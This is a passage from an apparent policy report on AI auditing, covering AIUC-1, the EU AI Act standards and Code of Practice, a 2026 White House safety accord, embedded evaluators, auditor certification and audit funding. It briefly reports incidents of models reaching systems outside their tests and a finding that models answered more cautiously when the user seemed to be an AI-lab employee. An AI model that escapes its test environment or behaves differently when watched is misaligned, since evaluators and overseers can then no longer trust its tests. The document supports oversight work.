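AIUC-1 comes closer to answering the hospital's question because it includes tests of the system itself. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents, publishes the standard. Its requirements cover six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Outside testers try to make the agent invent answers, produce harmful content or misuse its tools.

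In 2026 AIUC and the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, announced a joint offering that combines AIUC-1 certification with a SOC 2 examination. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, says it pairs established assurance practice with technical testing of agents, including quarterly retests. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, calls the offering promising.

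A SOC 2 examination covers a service company's controls over its customers' data and systems. The accountant always examines security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a particular date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The accountant issues an opinion, which may include reservations, so "SOC 2 certified" is imprecise.

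The hospital could learn from the offering's Type 2 report whether only authorised staff had changed the assistant since spring, and from its AIUC-1 tests how the assistant responded when someone tried to mislead it. Neither would necessarily include realistic messages about chest pain, so the hospital would have to ask for those.

Quarterly retesting is much more frequent than a yearly surveillance audit, but software that changes quickly can still run untested for weeks. If the supplier updates the assistant every fortnight, it will release about six versions between tests. Suppose an update just after a test raises the rate of missed chest-pain messages from 1% to 5%. In the 13 weeks before the next test, about 500 patients would write in with chest pain, and the assistant would miss about 25 of them instead of 5. If the supplier also reran a fixed set of tests after every update, the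 outside tester could use the quarterly visit to try new attacks.

A retesting schedule also does not set the sample size or the pass mark. Desai warns that better methods alone can't make the results credible, because assessors must also show expertise and independence.

### The European supporting standards

The EU AI Act states many of its requirements for high-risk systems, such as hiring tools, in general terms. Article 15, for instance, requires "an appropriate level of accuracy". Lawmakers left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which the European Commission requests from the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC. A company may comply in another way. But once the Commission cites a harmonised standard in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that a company following the standard meets the requirements it covers.

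The European Commission requested standards on ten subjects in May 2023, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed the original deadline of April 2025. In October 2025 they released the first draft, prEN 18286 on quality management, for public comment and adopted faster procedures meant to finish the main standards by the end of 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems and gave the late standards as a reason. Following a draft may be good preparation, but it creates no legal presumption of conformity with the Act until the finished standard is cited in the Official Journal.

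The EU could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 for its AI Act, because the standard helps an organisation manage AI in line with its own objectives, while the Act covers risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights. A company might reasonably accept a risk to its own revenue, but it has no right to accept a risk of harm to a job applicant on the applicant's behalf.

For most of the stand-alone uses that the Act lists as high-risk, the provider assesses its own compliance, without an outside auditor. The European standards will therefore often serve as criteria for self-assessment. The provider must repeat the assessment after a substantial modification.

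### External evaluation under the EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties under the AI Act. The Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Four of the six companies in the White House accord had therefore already committed to outside evaluation under the European code.

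Under the safety chapter, a developer must have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. The evaluators need technical skill, expertise in the risk and adequate information security, and must agree to protect confidential business information.

A developer can skip the external evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early for qualified evaluators and found none, though it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. Both exceptions are sensible, since repeating every test on a nearly identical model would waste scarce experts' time, and a shortage of evaluators should not block releases. But the developer makes the first judgement in each case, and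 a company in a hurry could overstate how similar its new model is to the old one.

The access terms are more specific than those in the other documents. After release, developers must give an adequate number of external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model and, where available, to its written-out reasoning and a version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not train on the evaluators' tests without permission, and they promise not to retaliate against evaluators who act in good faith and follow set rules.

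Under the code, each developer defines and justifies the level of risk it will accept, with no common threshold, and decides whether its model meets that level. External evaluators supply evidence for that decision but do not approve the release. The developer includes their reports in a larger report to the EU's AI Office, and must update the larger report if its case for accepting the risk is seriously undermined. The public gets summaries only as far as they are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks.

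Under a separate commitment on internal assurance, Gomez and colleagues explain, a signatory must assign responsibility for checking its risk management and report the results to its board or an equivalent body. They add that the code places no direct obligations on outside assurance providers and lets the company decide how to organise the work. The code requires signatories to use outsiders for testing models, but not for examining the company's risk management.

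### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the accord on 29 September 2026, after several of the companies had disclosed incidents in which models reached systems outside their tests. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, gives its other title, the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, summarises the "four layers" that every company training and deploying frontier models should have:

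- **Internal controls.** The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. It also ensures that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
- **An internal team.** This team checks that the controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended, and that the company fixes any problems.
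- **An external auditor or evaluator.** An independent outsider assesses whether the same controls, monitoring and detection are operating as intended.
- **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and make sure that the company fixes what they find.

The signatories were Sundar Pichai for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later government statements list SpaceX instead of xAI because xAI is now part of SpaceX (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list.

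The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update safety standards and best practices. According to Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the accord states that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, and that the companies will take them regardless. The accord, which Trump called "morally binding", creates no legal duty.

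The dates came on 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Stan lists five commitments. By 31 December 2026 each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for those controls. The fifth commitment is softer, since the company will only "aim" to have its independent board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

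### What the accord leaves open

The external auditor checks whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what they are intended to do. For example, a developer might have an alarm meant to alert staff within 24 hours if a model under test reaches the open internet. If an auditor confirmed that the alarm always met this target, the developer would satisfy the accord, even though a model could do a great deal of damage in 24 hours. The minimum standards due in January might narrow the problem, but they are also internal.

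The auditor's job is also unclear. In September the companies could choose an "auditor or evaluator", and the two often do different work. An evaluator might test a model for dangerous abilities and never look at the controls around it. Under the White House's December statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring could mean checking the controls, as the accord describes, or watching the models directly.

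Desai mainly criticises the accord for not defining who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires, or how to handle conflicts of interest. As a result, two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. In one of Desai's examples, an evaluator reviews controls that it helped to design. In another, an evaluator agrees to a narrow scope and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system.

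Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial relationships before work begins, defined criteria and independent review of the assessors' work. Schellman would probably gain business from such rules, especially if they favoured accredited firms. This is a reason to be wary of Desai's remedy, but the accord's text supports the criticism. Desai also says expectations should be practical for smaller developers, since an expensive process would shut them out.

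The accord also doesn't specify what access the auditor must have or how often the auditor must return. The auditor reports to the board committee, and nothing in the four layers requires the company to publish the report or even a summary.

### The evaluators named so far

Individual companies are filling some of these gaps. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) cites the accord and says the company has begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. It says evaluators should have expertise in testing frontier models and hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

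Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture, while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this area over five years. Accenture's team will test models and their safeguards and assess the models' alignment. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses deploy AI, the kind of commercial relationship that Desai wants assessors to disclose. In the same announcement, Anthropic acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report.

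OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Its protocols cover scope, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods, conversations with employees and publication. The accord does not mention several of these topics.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but several researchers think the programme falls well short. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors have very narrow scopes (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). She said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI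 before any substantive conversation. OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that there are no standards for embedded evaluations, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. One of its staff described the access to sensitive tools and models as "deep".

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, notes that OpenAI presents the programme as meeting its commitments under the accord, and he finds this plausible. If the programme does meet them, the accord requires less than OpenAI's chief executive promised 17 days before the signing.

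Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Jacek Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents can be as useless as none. But he fears that auditors with a desk and a badge at the company will make friends with the staff and find it harder to criticise them. Chiodo also objects to Anthropic's right to redact security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary material. Amodei has said the company could not redact a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Having someone other than the company check each redaction against that promise would answer much of Chiodo's objection.

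A model may also behave differently with evaluators inside a company. Krywko reports that Transluce varied the user's apparent identity while keeping the tasks the same. The effects were small on average, but the models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work at an AI lab. An evaluator using a staff account should therefore repeat some tests as an ordinary customer.

Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX do not appear to have named their external auditors yet. They will be a better test of the accord than Anthropic and OpenAI, whose leaders had promised embedded evaluators before signing it.

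### The case for a voluntary start

The accord's supporters say companies should take responsibility for their own technology. Trump praised "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump's adviser David Sacks credited the companies with "accepting responsibility" for safety. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Zuckerberg stressed the need for public confidence that the technology works as intended. Amodei signed the accord but called it only "a start".

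Speed is a better argument for it. Sixteen days after the signing, METR's team had begun to get access to Anthropic. Legislation is slower. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills now before Congress that would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Two of them, the MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts, would rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies. Even if Congress passed the SAFE AI Act, most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

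A voluntary period could also give lawmakers a model to copy. Nobody knows yet how much access an embedded evaluator needs or which disputes will come up, so a law written now might set the wrong requirements. Outside evaluators have already produced findings that matter to the public. According to NPR, a recent report on how much Anthropic's use of AI was speeding up its model development prompted calls for new regulation.

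But lawmakers can only learn from pilots whose terms and results they can see, and a company can shrink a voluntary programme whenever it becomes inconvenient. The argument for waiting would be much stronger if all six companies published their auditors' contracts, the access they refused, and at least a summary of each report, which they could do without a new law.

### The documents compared

| Document | Scope | Criteria | Auditor's access | Retesting | Publication |
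|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | An organisation's management of AI | Clauses 4–10; the company sets performance targets | Records, staff and processes within the chosen scope | Surveillance at least yearly; three-year certificate | Certificate, not the audit report |
| AIUC-1 with SOC 2 | AI agents and the provider's controls | AIUC-1 requirements; AICPA criteria for controls | The working agent; evidence about controls | Technical tests every quarter | Certificate; SOC 2 report for restricted readers |
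| European supporting standards | High-risk systems under the AI Act | Technical detail for the Act's requirements | Often none, because the provider assesses itself | After a substantial modification | Provider's declaration of conformity |
| EU Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer sets and justifies acceptable risk | Most capable version; reasoning and version with fewest safeguards, if available | When the case for accepting the risk weakens | Reports to the AI Office; public summaries where needed |
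| White House accord | Controls on frontier models | "Operating as intended" | Not specified | Not specified | Reports to a board committee; no public duty |

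## Who could certify AI auditors, and against what criteria

The White House accord does not specify who is qualified to audit an AI developer, and hardly any other rule does, so almost anyone can work as an AI auditor. According to IPIE's *Towards A Global AI Auditing Framework* (2025), current AI audits rarely involve independent auditors or provide enough evidence.

A hospital that receives a favourable audit report on its patient-message assistant also needs to know whether the auditor knows how to test a model and whether the supplier is the auditor's biggest client, but it cannot easily find out. It would be more efficient for one body to check auditors for every hospital and withdraw an auditor's credential if its work turned out to be bad.

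### What a certifier would check

To be useful to a hospital, an auditor must be able to test the model as well as be honest. Brundage and colleagues want frontier auditors to have deep expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, plus specialist knowledge of subjects such as biological weapons. Few organisations have all of this expertise, so Brundage and colleagues would let a lead auditor hire subcontractors but hold it responsible for the whole audit.

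A certifier could test auditors' competence directly, as accreditation bodies do with laboratories. In a laboratory proficiency test, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and compares their results with a known answer. For AI auditors, the certifier could plant faults in a model and count how many each applicant finds. A score of two out of ten, for example, would show more about an applicant's skill than an exam could.

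Independence is harder to define in AI auditing because many of the best-qualified people own shares in the companies they would audit. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding any direct stake in the audited company and require everyone else on the team to disclose theirs. Recent employees of a developer could work as subcontractors on narrow technical tasks, but not lead the audit. Audit firms would also have to keep auditing separate from consulting and avoid depending on any one client.

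Other industries typically limit the fees a firm can earn from one client to 10% or 15% of its annual total. An audit firm that worked only for the six companies in the accord, and charged them equal fees, would earn about 17% of its total from each and exceed both limits. It would need at least seven clients paying equal fees to stay under 15%, and eleven to stay under 10%. Brundage and colleagues accept that frontier AI may need a higher limit, though audit firms could also take on other kinds of client.

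The certifier would then check that the auditor's method and records are good enough for a second auditor to repeat the work. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an oversight body have some audits repeated by another auditor with the same access. This would be an excellent check but would roughly double the cost of each repeated audit.

Auditors who face no liability may be careless, but if they could lose everything, they will turn down the most dangerous systems, which most need auditing. Auditors usually have much less capital than developers, and a developer whose share price fell after a critical report might sue. Brundage and colleagues propose a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practice. They would design it so that it never freed both the auditor and the developer from liability for the same harm.

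Finally, the certifier needs sanctions it is willing to use. Brundage and colleagues mention fines and loss of accreditation. They also suggest that lead auditors personally sign their findings, a practice that research on financial auditing has found to improve results.

### ISO/IEC 42006

International standards bodies have already turned some of these criteria into rules. ISO (2025) published ISO/IEC 42006 in July 2025 for the certifiers that audit organisations against ISO/IEC 42001, the AI management system standard, and for the accreditation bodies that assess those certifiers. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report*, a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces many clauses of ISO/IEC 42006.

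Its clearest rule bars a certifier from advising its certification clients on management systems for AI, information security, data protection or risk. Otherwise the certifier could design a client's risk process and then certify its own work, or let clients believe that buying its advice would make certification easier. It also may not carry out a client's internal audits, even if it calls them "assessments". It may teach public courses with generic content. During an audit, it may point out room for improvement but may not recommend specific solutions.

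ISO/IEC 42006 also sets minimum experience. Each auditor needs:

- education or training equivalent to a university degree;
- four years of full-time work in IT or data protection, plus a year or more of AI-related work;
- 24 hours of training in auditing AI management systems;
- ten days of auditing, or three full management system audits, within the past five years.

The certifier must have insurance or a similar arrangement, with cover in proportion to its clients' turnover. This protection covers failures in the certification work, not harm from the client's product. Before the audit, the certifier must ask whether the client will withhold anything, such as source code or raw data. If an adequate audit is impossible without the withheld material, the audit can't go ahead until the client arranges access.

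These rules are sensible, and several are stricter than anything in the accord. But the audit uses the criteria of ISO/IEC 42001, so a certifier could follow every rule without sending the hospital's assistant a message. The required year of AI experience could be spent writing AI policies. Every certificate must state that it does not authorise the labelling of products. Esther Mallowah, head of technology policy at the accountants' institute ICAEW, warns in ICAEW's *New standard for firms certifying AI management systems* (2025) that people sometimes wrongly assume the standard covers all AI audits.

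ISO/IEC 42006 forbids certifiers to outsource audits to other organisations, although they may contract individual experts. This rule would be awkward for audits of models. Brundage and colleagues expect frontier audits to depend on several organisations working together, because no single one has all the skills.

ISO notes that certifiers can build ISO/IEC 42006 into wider schemes for AI products under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers. Such a scheme would still need criteria for how the product should behave.

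### National accreditation bodies

The simplest plan would be to extend the existing system for products such as kettles, so that national accreditation bodies check AI auditors as they already check laboratories. These bodies have started with AI management systems. In the United States, the national accreditation board ANAB has accredited Schellman, which certified Anthropic's AI management system in January 2025. India's NABCB has an application form ready.

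Standards bodies and established certifiers support this approach. BSI (2025), Britain's national standards body, said ISO/IEC 42006 would protect against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI also sells certification to ISO/IEC 42001, so it gains if customers insist on accredited certificates.

The main objection to having accreditation bodies certify AI auditors is that they need a standard to check against, and none exists for auditing frontier models. Without one, an accreditation body could confirm only that an auditor's paperwork is good. But accreditation could begin before there is a complete standard. Under ISO/IEC 17025, laboratories are accredited for particular tests, so a laboratory could seek accreditation for measuring how often an AI medical assistant misses chest pain, using a fixed method and a stated sample size. That would soon help hospitals that use the assistant,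 though it would do little to help an auditor decide whether a frontier developer is hiding something.

### Certificates for individuals, and the British plan

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology counted 524 firms selling AI assurance in Britain, 84 of which specialised in it. In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* of September 2025, the department considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying their methods, and accrediting the firms they work for. It chose to begin with individuals, because the standards that the other two options depend on were still immature and the methods were changing quickly.

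In the roadmap, the department planned to bring together a consortium that would first write a voluntary code of ethics, then work on a skills framework and on what information auditors need from companies. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods, with applications due to open in spring 2026. None of these steps certifies auditors yet, and a voluntary code has little force until somebody can expel members for breaking it.

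ISACA, a professional association of information technology auditors, launched a certificate in AI auditing in 2025 for people who already hold a recognised audit qualification. The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors (IAAA) hopes eventually to investigate members who do not follow its standards, according to IAPP's *A new association wants to professionalize the AI auditing industry*.

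Brundage and colleagues propose a more ambitious certification programme. Its basic tier would cover AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and auditors could add endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity or alignment. Organisations would earn accreditation partly through their certified staff. People without certificates could still do technical work on an audit, so academic researchers, including graduate students, could contribute while they trained.

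A personal certificate can follow an auditor from a large firm to a small non-profit, and losing it would harm the auditor's career. But it can't make the employer independent. A well-qualified auditor whose firm relies on one client for half its income has the same reason to be lenient as an unqualified one, and only rules for firms can address that. Exams also favour people who are good at exams, and in a field this young the questions may be out of date within a year. Practical tests in which candidates look for planted faults would address these problems with exams.

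### EU notified bodies

Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies must be independent of the companies they assess, employ competent staff and normally carry liability insurance. The member state that designated a notified body can restrict, suspend or withdraw its designation. Makers of some products that contain AI, such as many medical devices, cannot sell them without a notified body's certificate.

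This gives notified bodies far more power than a voluntary certifier. But manufacturers usually choose and pay their notified body. In the PIP breast implant scandal, a notified body had approved the manufacturer's quality system while the company was filling implants with unapproved silicone. Defenders can point out that the EU later tightened its rules for medical devices, and that designating authorities can now watch notified bodies more closely.

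Notified bodies would be a natural choice for the hospital's assistant if the law classed it as a medical device that needed outside assessment. They have no comparable role for general-purpose models, which the European Commission's AI Office oversees. The EU could extend their role, but most built their expertise on physical products and would have to compete with AI developers for staff.

### The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board

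Brundage and colleagues want governments to create a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modeled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Farley and Lansang (2025) also draw on financial auditing and argue for compulsory AI audits by professional auditors under government oversight.

Congress set up the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) in the Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Before then, American audit firms had mostly reviewed one another. Now a firm must register with the PCAOB before it can audit a company listed in the United States. The board inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year and the others at least once every three years, and it can fine or bar firms and individuals. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints the board's members and approves its budget and standards.

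PCAOB inspectors pick audits mainly by risk, with some chosen at random (Ho and Flook, 2026, *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*). They review the auditor's files to judge whether the auditor had enough evidence for its opinion at the time. A deficiency in this evidence does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The table gives the share of inspected audits with such a deficiency, by year of inspection.

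| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These four combined (the "Big Four") | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

Across all firms the rate was 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. Audits of brokerage firms did worse, with faults in 66% of those inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). More than twenty years after Congress created the board, its inspectors still find serious gaps in a large share of the audits they pick, and hardly anyone would know about those gaps without the inspections.

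The Big Four's latest inspection results are good news if they are accurate. EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) calculates that the drop from 20% to 8% had about a 1 in 14,000 chance of being random, and suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. The PCAOB dated all four firms' reports the same day in 2025 and published a study of the improvement, but in 2026 it dated them up to nine weeks apart and published no such study. Some firms may have persuaded the board to remove findings, though the post describes this as speculation about a confidential process.

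The post's comparison starts in 2022, which makes the drop look stranger than it is. Thomson Reuters gives the Big Four's rate as 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021. The rate more than doubled in two years and later fell by over two thirds. Outsiders can't tell how much of either change came from changes in the audits and how much from changes in the inspections. The PCAOB could make this easier to judge by publishing separate results for the audits it picks at random, and an AI board should do so from the start.

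### The board's money and political standing

The PCAOB gets most of its money from a compulsory yearly fee on listed companies and brokers, so it doesn't depend on the goodwill of the firms it inspects. Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB’s 2026 Budget With Major Cuts to Spending* (2026) puts the PCAOB's 2026 budget at $362.1 million, 9.4% less than the year before. Of the $306 million fee, listed companies pay $280.3 million, and brokers and dealers pay the rest.

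That protects the board from auditors but not from politicians. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC has since replaced all but one of the board's members. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that the new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor. The SEC also cut the board chair's pay by 52% and the other members' by 42%, though SEC Chair Paul Atkins still calls the board's mission "crucial", according to CFO Dive.

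The board is also changing course. Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*, reported that in August 2026 it planned to close its investor advocate's office. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* describes a proposal to drop a rule adopted in 2024 that requires the largest audit firms to hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control. Umesh (2026), in *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*, says the board will direct enforcement at misconduct that causes demonstrable financial damage. An AI board with that policy would be no use against the worst risks, because it would punish a bad audit only after an accident had happened.

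To guard against capture, Brundage and colleagues propose that several governments appoint and remove the AI board's members, that its funding come from different sources, and that people from outside the AI and audit industries have significant representation. Involving several governments would make it harder for any one of them to weaken the board, but it would also make the board harder to set up, because they would have to agree first.

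An AI board might also have only six or so frontier developers' audits to inspect each year, compared with the 256 Big Four audits the PCAOB inspected in 2025. If it inspected six and found nothing wrong, the auditors' underlying failure rate could still be as high as 39%, at the 95% confidence level. The board would learn more from having a few audits repeated in full than from counting deficiencies.

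### An audit standards board

In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with who keeps audit standards up to date than with who inspects auditors. They argue that fixed standards can do harm because such standards multiply, contradict one another and go out of date while companies still claim credit for meeting them. For example, an audit standard written for ChatGPT at its launch in 2022 would have been useless by the end of 2023, after OpenAI had changed the underlying model and added images.

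Manheim and colleagues propose a permanent board that would keep issuing guidance as new questions came up. It would set principles, add adaptable rules where necessary, and cover companies' development processes and safety culture as well as their products. It would also insist that a company can fail an audit. Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report dangerous faults even if the company fixes them before release, because the company's own checks missed them. They would even be suspicious of a company that had recorded no safety failures of its own before the audit.

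Their comparison with finance is slightly off, because the US Financial Accounting Standards Board, which they call an audit board, writes the rules for companies' accounts, not for auditors. The board still shows that a specialist body can answer new questions continually without waiting for a legislature.

Manheim and colleagues do not decide how to fund or structure the board, or whether it should accredit auditors at all. They want companies, auditors, regulators and international agencies to work that out together. This is reasonable for an academic paper, but it leaves the most contentious choices to a group that includes the companies whose influence they fear. They answer that a board works only if the industry accepts it, and that the alternative is standards written by industry alone. If the board did not accredit anyone, it could complement an auditor of auditors but not replace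 it.

### State-licensed private verifiers

Other proposals would have the government license private organisations to do the checking. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, call this a "regulatory market". The government would set a required outcome, such as a maximum accident rate. Licensed private regulators would compete to find effective ways of achieving it at the lowest cost, and each AI company would have to hire one. The government would check the results and revoke the licences of regulators that failed to achieve the outcome.

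Fathom, an American non-profit, promotes a version with "independent verification organisations". One of its staff is among Brundage's co-authors. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would originally have let the attorney general designate such bodies. Their certification would have given a developer a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill did not become law that year, but the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills now before Congress would also rely on such bodies.

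The supporters' best argument is that a private verifier can move quickly, because it can hire at market salaries and change its tests within weeks. The risk is that developers will choose the most lenient verifier. Hadfield and Clark answer that the government can revoke a verifier's licence, so a lenient verifier would eventually lose its business.

That answer works when failures are common enough to count. A state could measure how many chest-pain messages each verifier's clients miss and soon learn which verifiers were too lax. It works badly for rare disasters. If a lax verifier's clients had a 5% chance of a disaster each year, there would be an 81% chance that four years passed without one and the verifier kept its licence. For those risks, the state would have to inspect the verifier's work directly, much as the PCAOB does.

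The quality of auditors matters even more if passing an audit gives a company a defence against lawsuits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a broad liability shield in return for shallow audits by unqualified auditors would leave almost everyone worse off. They think the case for a shield is strongest where users knowingly misuse a system in ways that even best practice could not plausibly have prevented. A law could offer a smaller reward, such as easier access to government contracts, until the auditors had a track record to judge.

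### Government AI institutes

Government testing bodies, such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, already have staff who can test frontier models, and some can see classified information about weapons. They could certify auditors more competently than most accreditation bodies.

But neither institute was set up to certify auditors. The British institute has presented itself since its founding as a research body, not a regulator, and it does not declare models safe. Both institutes test models under voluntary agreements with developers, so they might hesitate to disqualify an auditor whom a developer liked. If they kept running their own tests, they would also be judging organisations that do similar work.

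An institute would avoid most of these problems if it only built the models with planted faults, kept the answers secret, and sent the scores to whichever body issues the certificates. Few other organisations could make a realistic test for an auditor of biological risks without publishing something dangerous.

### Who could pay the auditors

None of these certifiers would automatically change who pays for audits. Even in American finance, the compulsory fee funds the PCAOB, while each listed company still pays its own auditor. Brundage and colleagues say an auditor's pay must never depend on the result, but that this is not enough, because an auditor may still expect to lose the next contract if its report is harsh. They wanted to see progress towards other payment models by the end of 2026. In the largest arrangement so far, between Anthropic and Accenture, the developer pays.

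| Who pays | How it would work | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| The audited company, with safeguards | Fixed fee agreed in advance, public contract terms, limits on reliance on one client | Cheapest to start, but the auditor still wants to be rehired |
| All developers, through a levy | An independent body collects the money and assigns the auditors | Audit fees plus the body's own costs; companies lose their choice of auditor |
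| Government | Public money pays private auditors or official ones | Taxpayers pay, and budgets change with politics |
| Insurers | The insurer commissions an audit before it sets a premium | Companies pay through premiums; uninsured harms get little attention |
| Customers and investors | They buy reports or subscribe to them | Each can wait for others to pay, and buyers may want the results kept private |
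| Philanthropists | Grants to non-profit auditors | Money may run out, and some donors may own shares in AI companies |

Insurers have an interest in accurate audits because they lose money when an auditor misses something. But Brundage and colleagues think insurance suits the everyday risks of using AI better than the deeply uncertain risks of developing frontier models. An insurer might therefore pay to find out how often the hospital's assistant misses chest pain, but have much less reason to investigate a disaster that would bankrupt it anyway.

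A levy looks like the best option for frontier developers. Brundage and colleagues roughly estimate that an AAL-2 audit would cost $1 million or more. At that price, auditing all six companies in the accord would cost upwards of $6 million a year, and repeating two of those audits would add at least $2 million. Anthropic and Accenture plan to invest an average of at least $400 million a year in embedded evaluation, which is more than the PCAOB's whole budget. The companies can clearly afford the levy. Smaller developers might not be able to, so it should rise with revenue, as the PCAOB's fee rises with a company's market value.

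Under a levy, whoever assigns the auditors gains a lot of power and could assign them badly or as a favour. Assigning them at random from a list of qualified firms would remove most of that power. Researchers have tried this, together with payment from a central pool, with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat. In frontier AI, random assignment would require more than two or three qualified firms.

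## How laws and plans move AI oversight to sector regulators

Nobody yet certifies auditors of frontier AI, but medicines agencies, aviation authorities and banking supervisors already have inspectors, budgets and the power to take products off the market. Governments can bring AI under these regulators by three legal routes. A regulator can use its existing powers, a legislature can give it new duties, or the legislature can take one field out of a general AI law and write the AI requirements into that field's own law.

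Regulators can act most quickly under their existing powers, because many sector laws apply whatever technology a company uses. A law that defines a medical device by its purpose covers tumour-detection software as well as scanners. American lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, whether a clerk or a model made the decision. But an old law covers only the types of business it specifies, which seldom include developers of general-purpose models.

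A legislature can extend sector regulators' reach. A British law of 2023 lets the Treasury designate outside suppliers on which the financial system depends, which could include AI developers, and financial regulators can then supervise those suppliers directly. The EU's AI Act instead makes financial supervisors responsible for enforcing its rules on high-risk AI that banks use in their financial services, so people who know banking apply the criteria of a general law.

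Replacing the general law with a sector's own law is a bigger step, and the EU took it for machinery in July 2026.

### Annex I of the EU AI Act

Annex I of the AI Act lists EU product laws in two sections. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by a law in either section, or a safety component of one, and that law requires the product to undergo a third-party conformity assessment.

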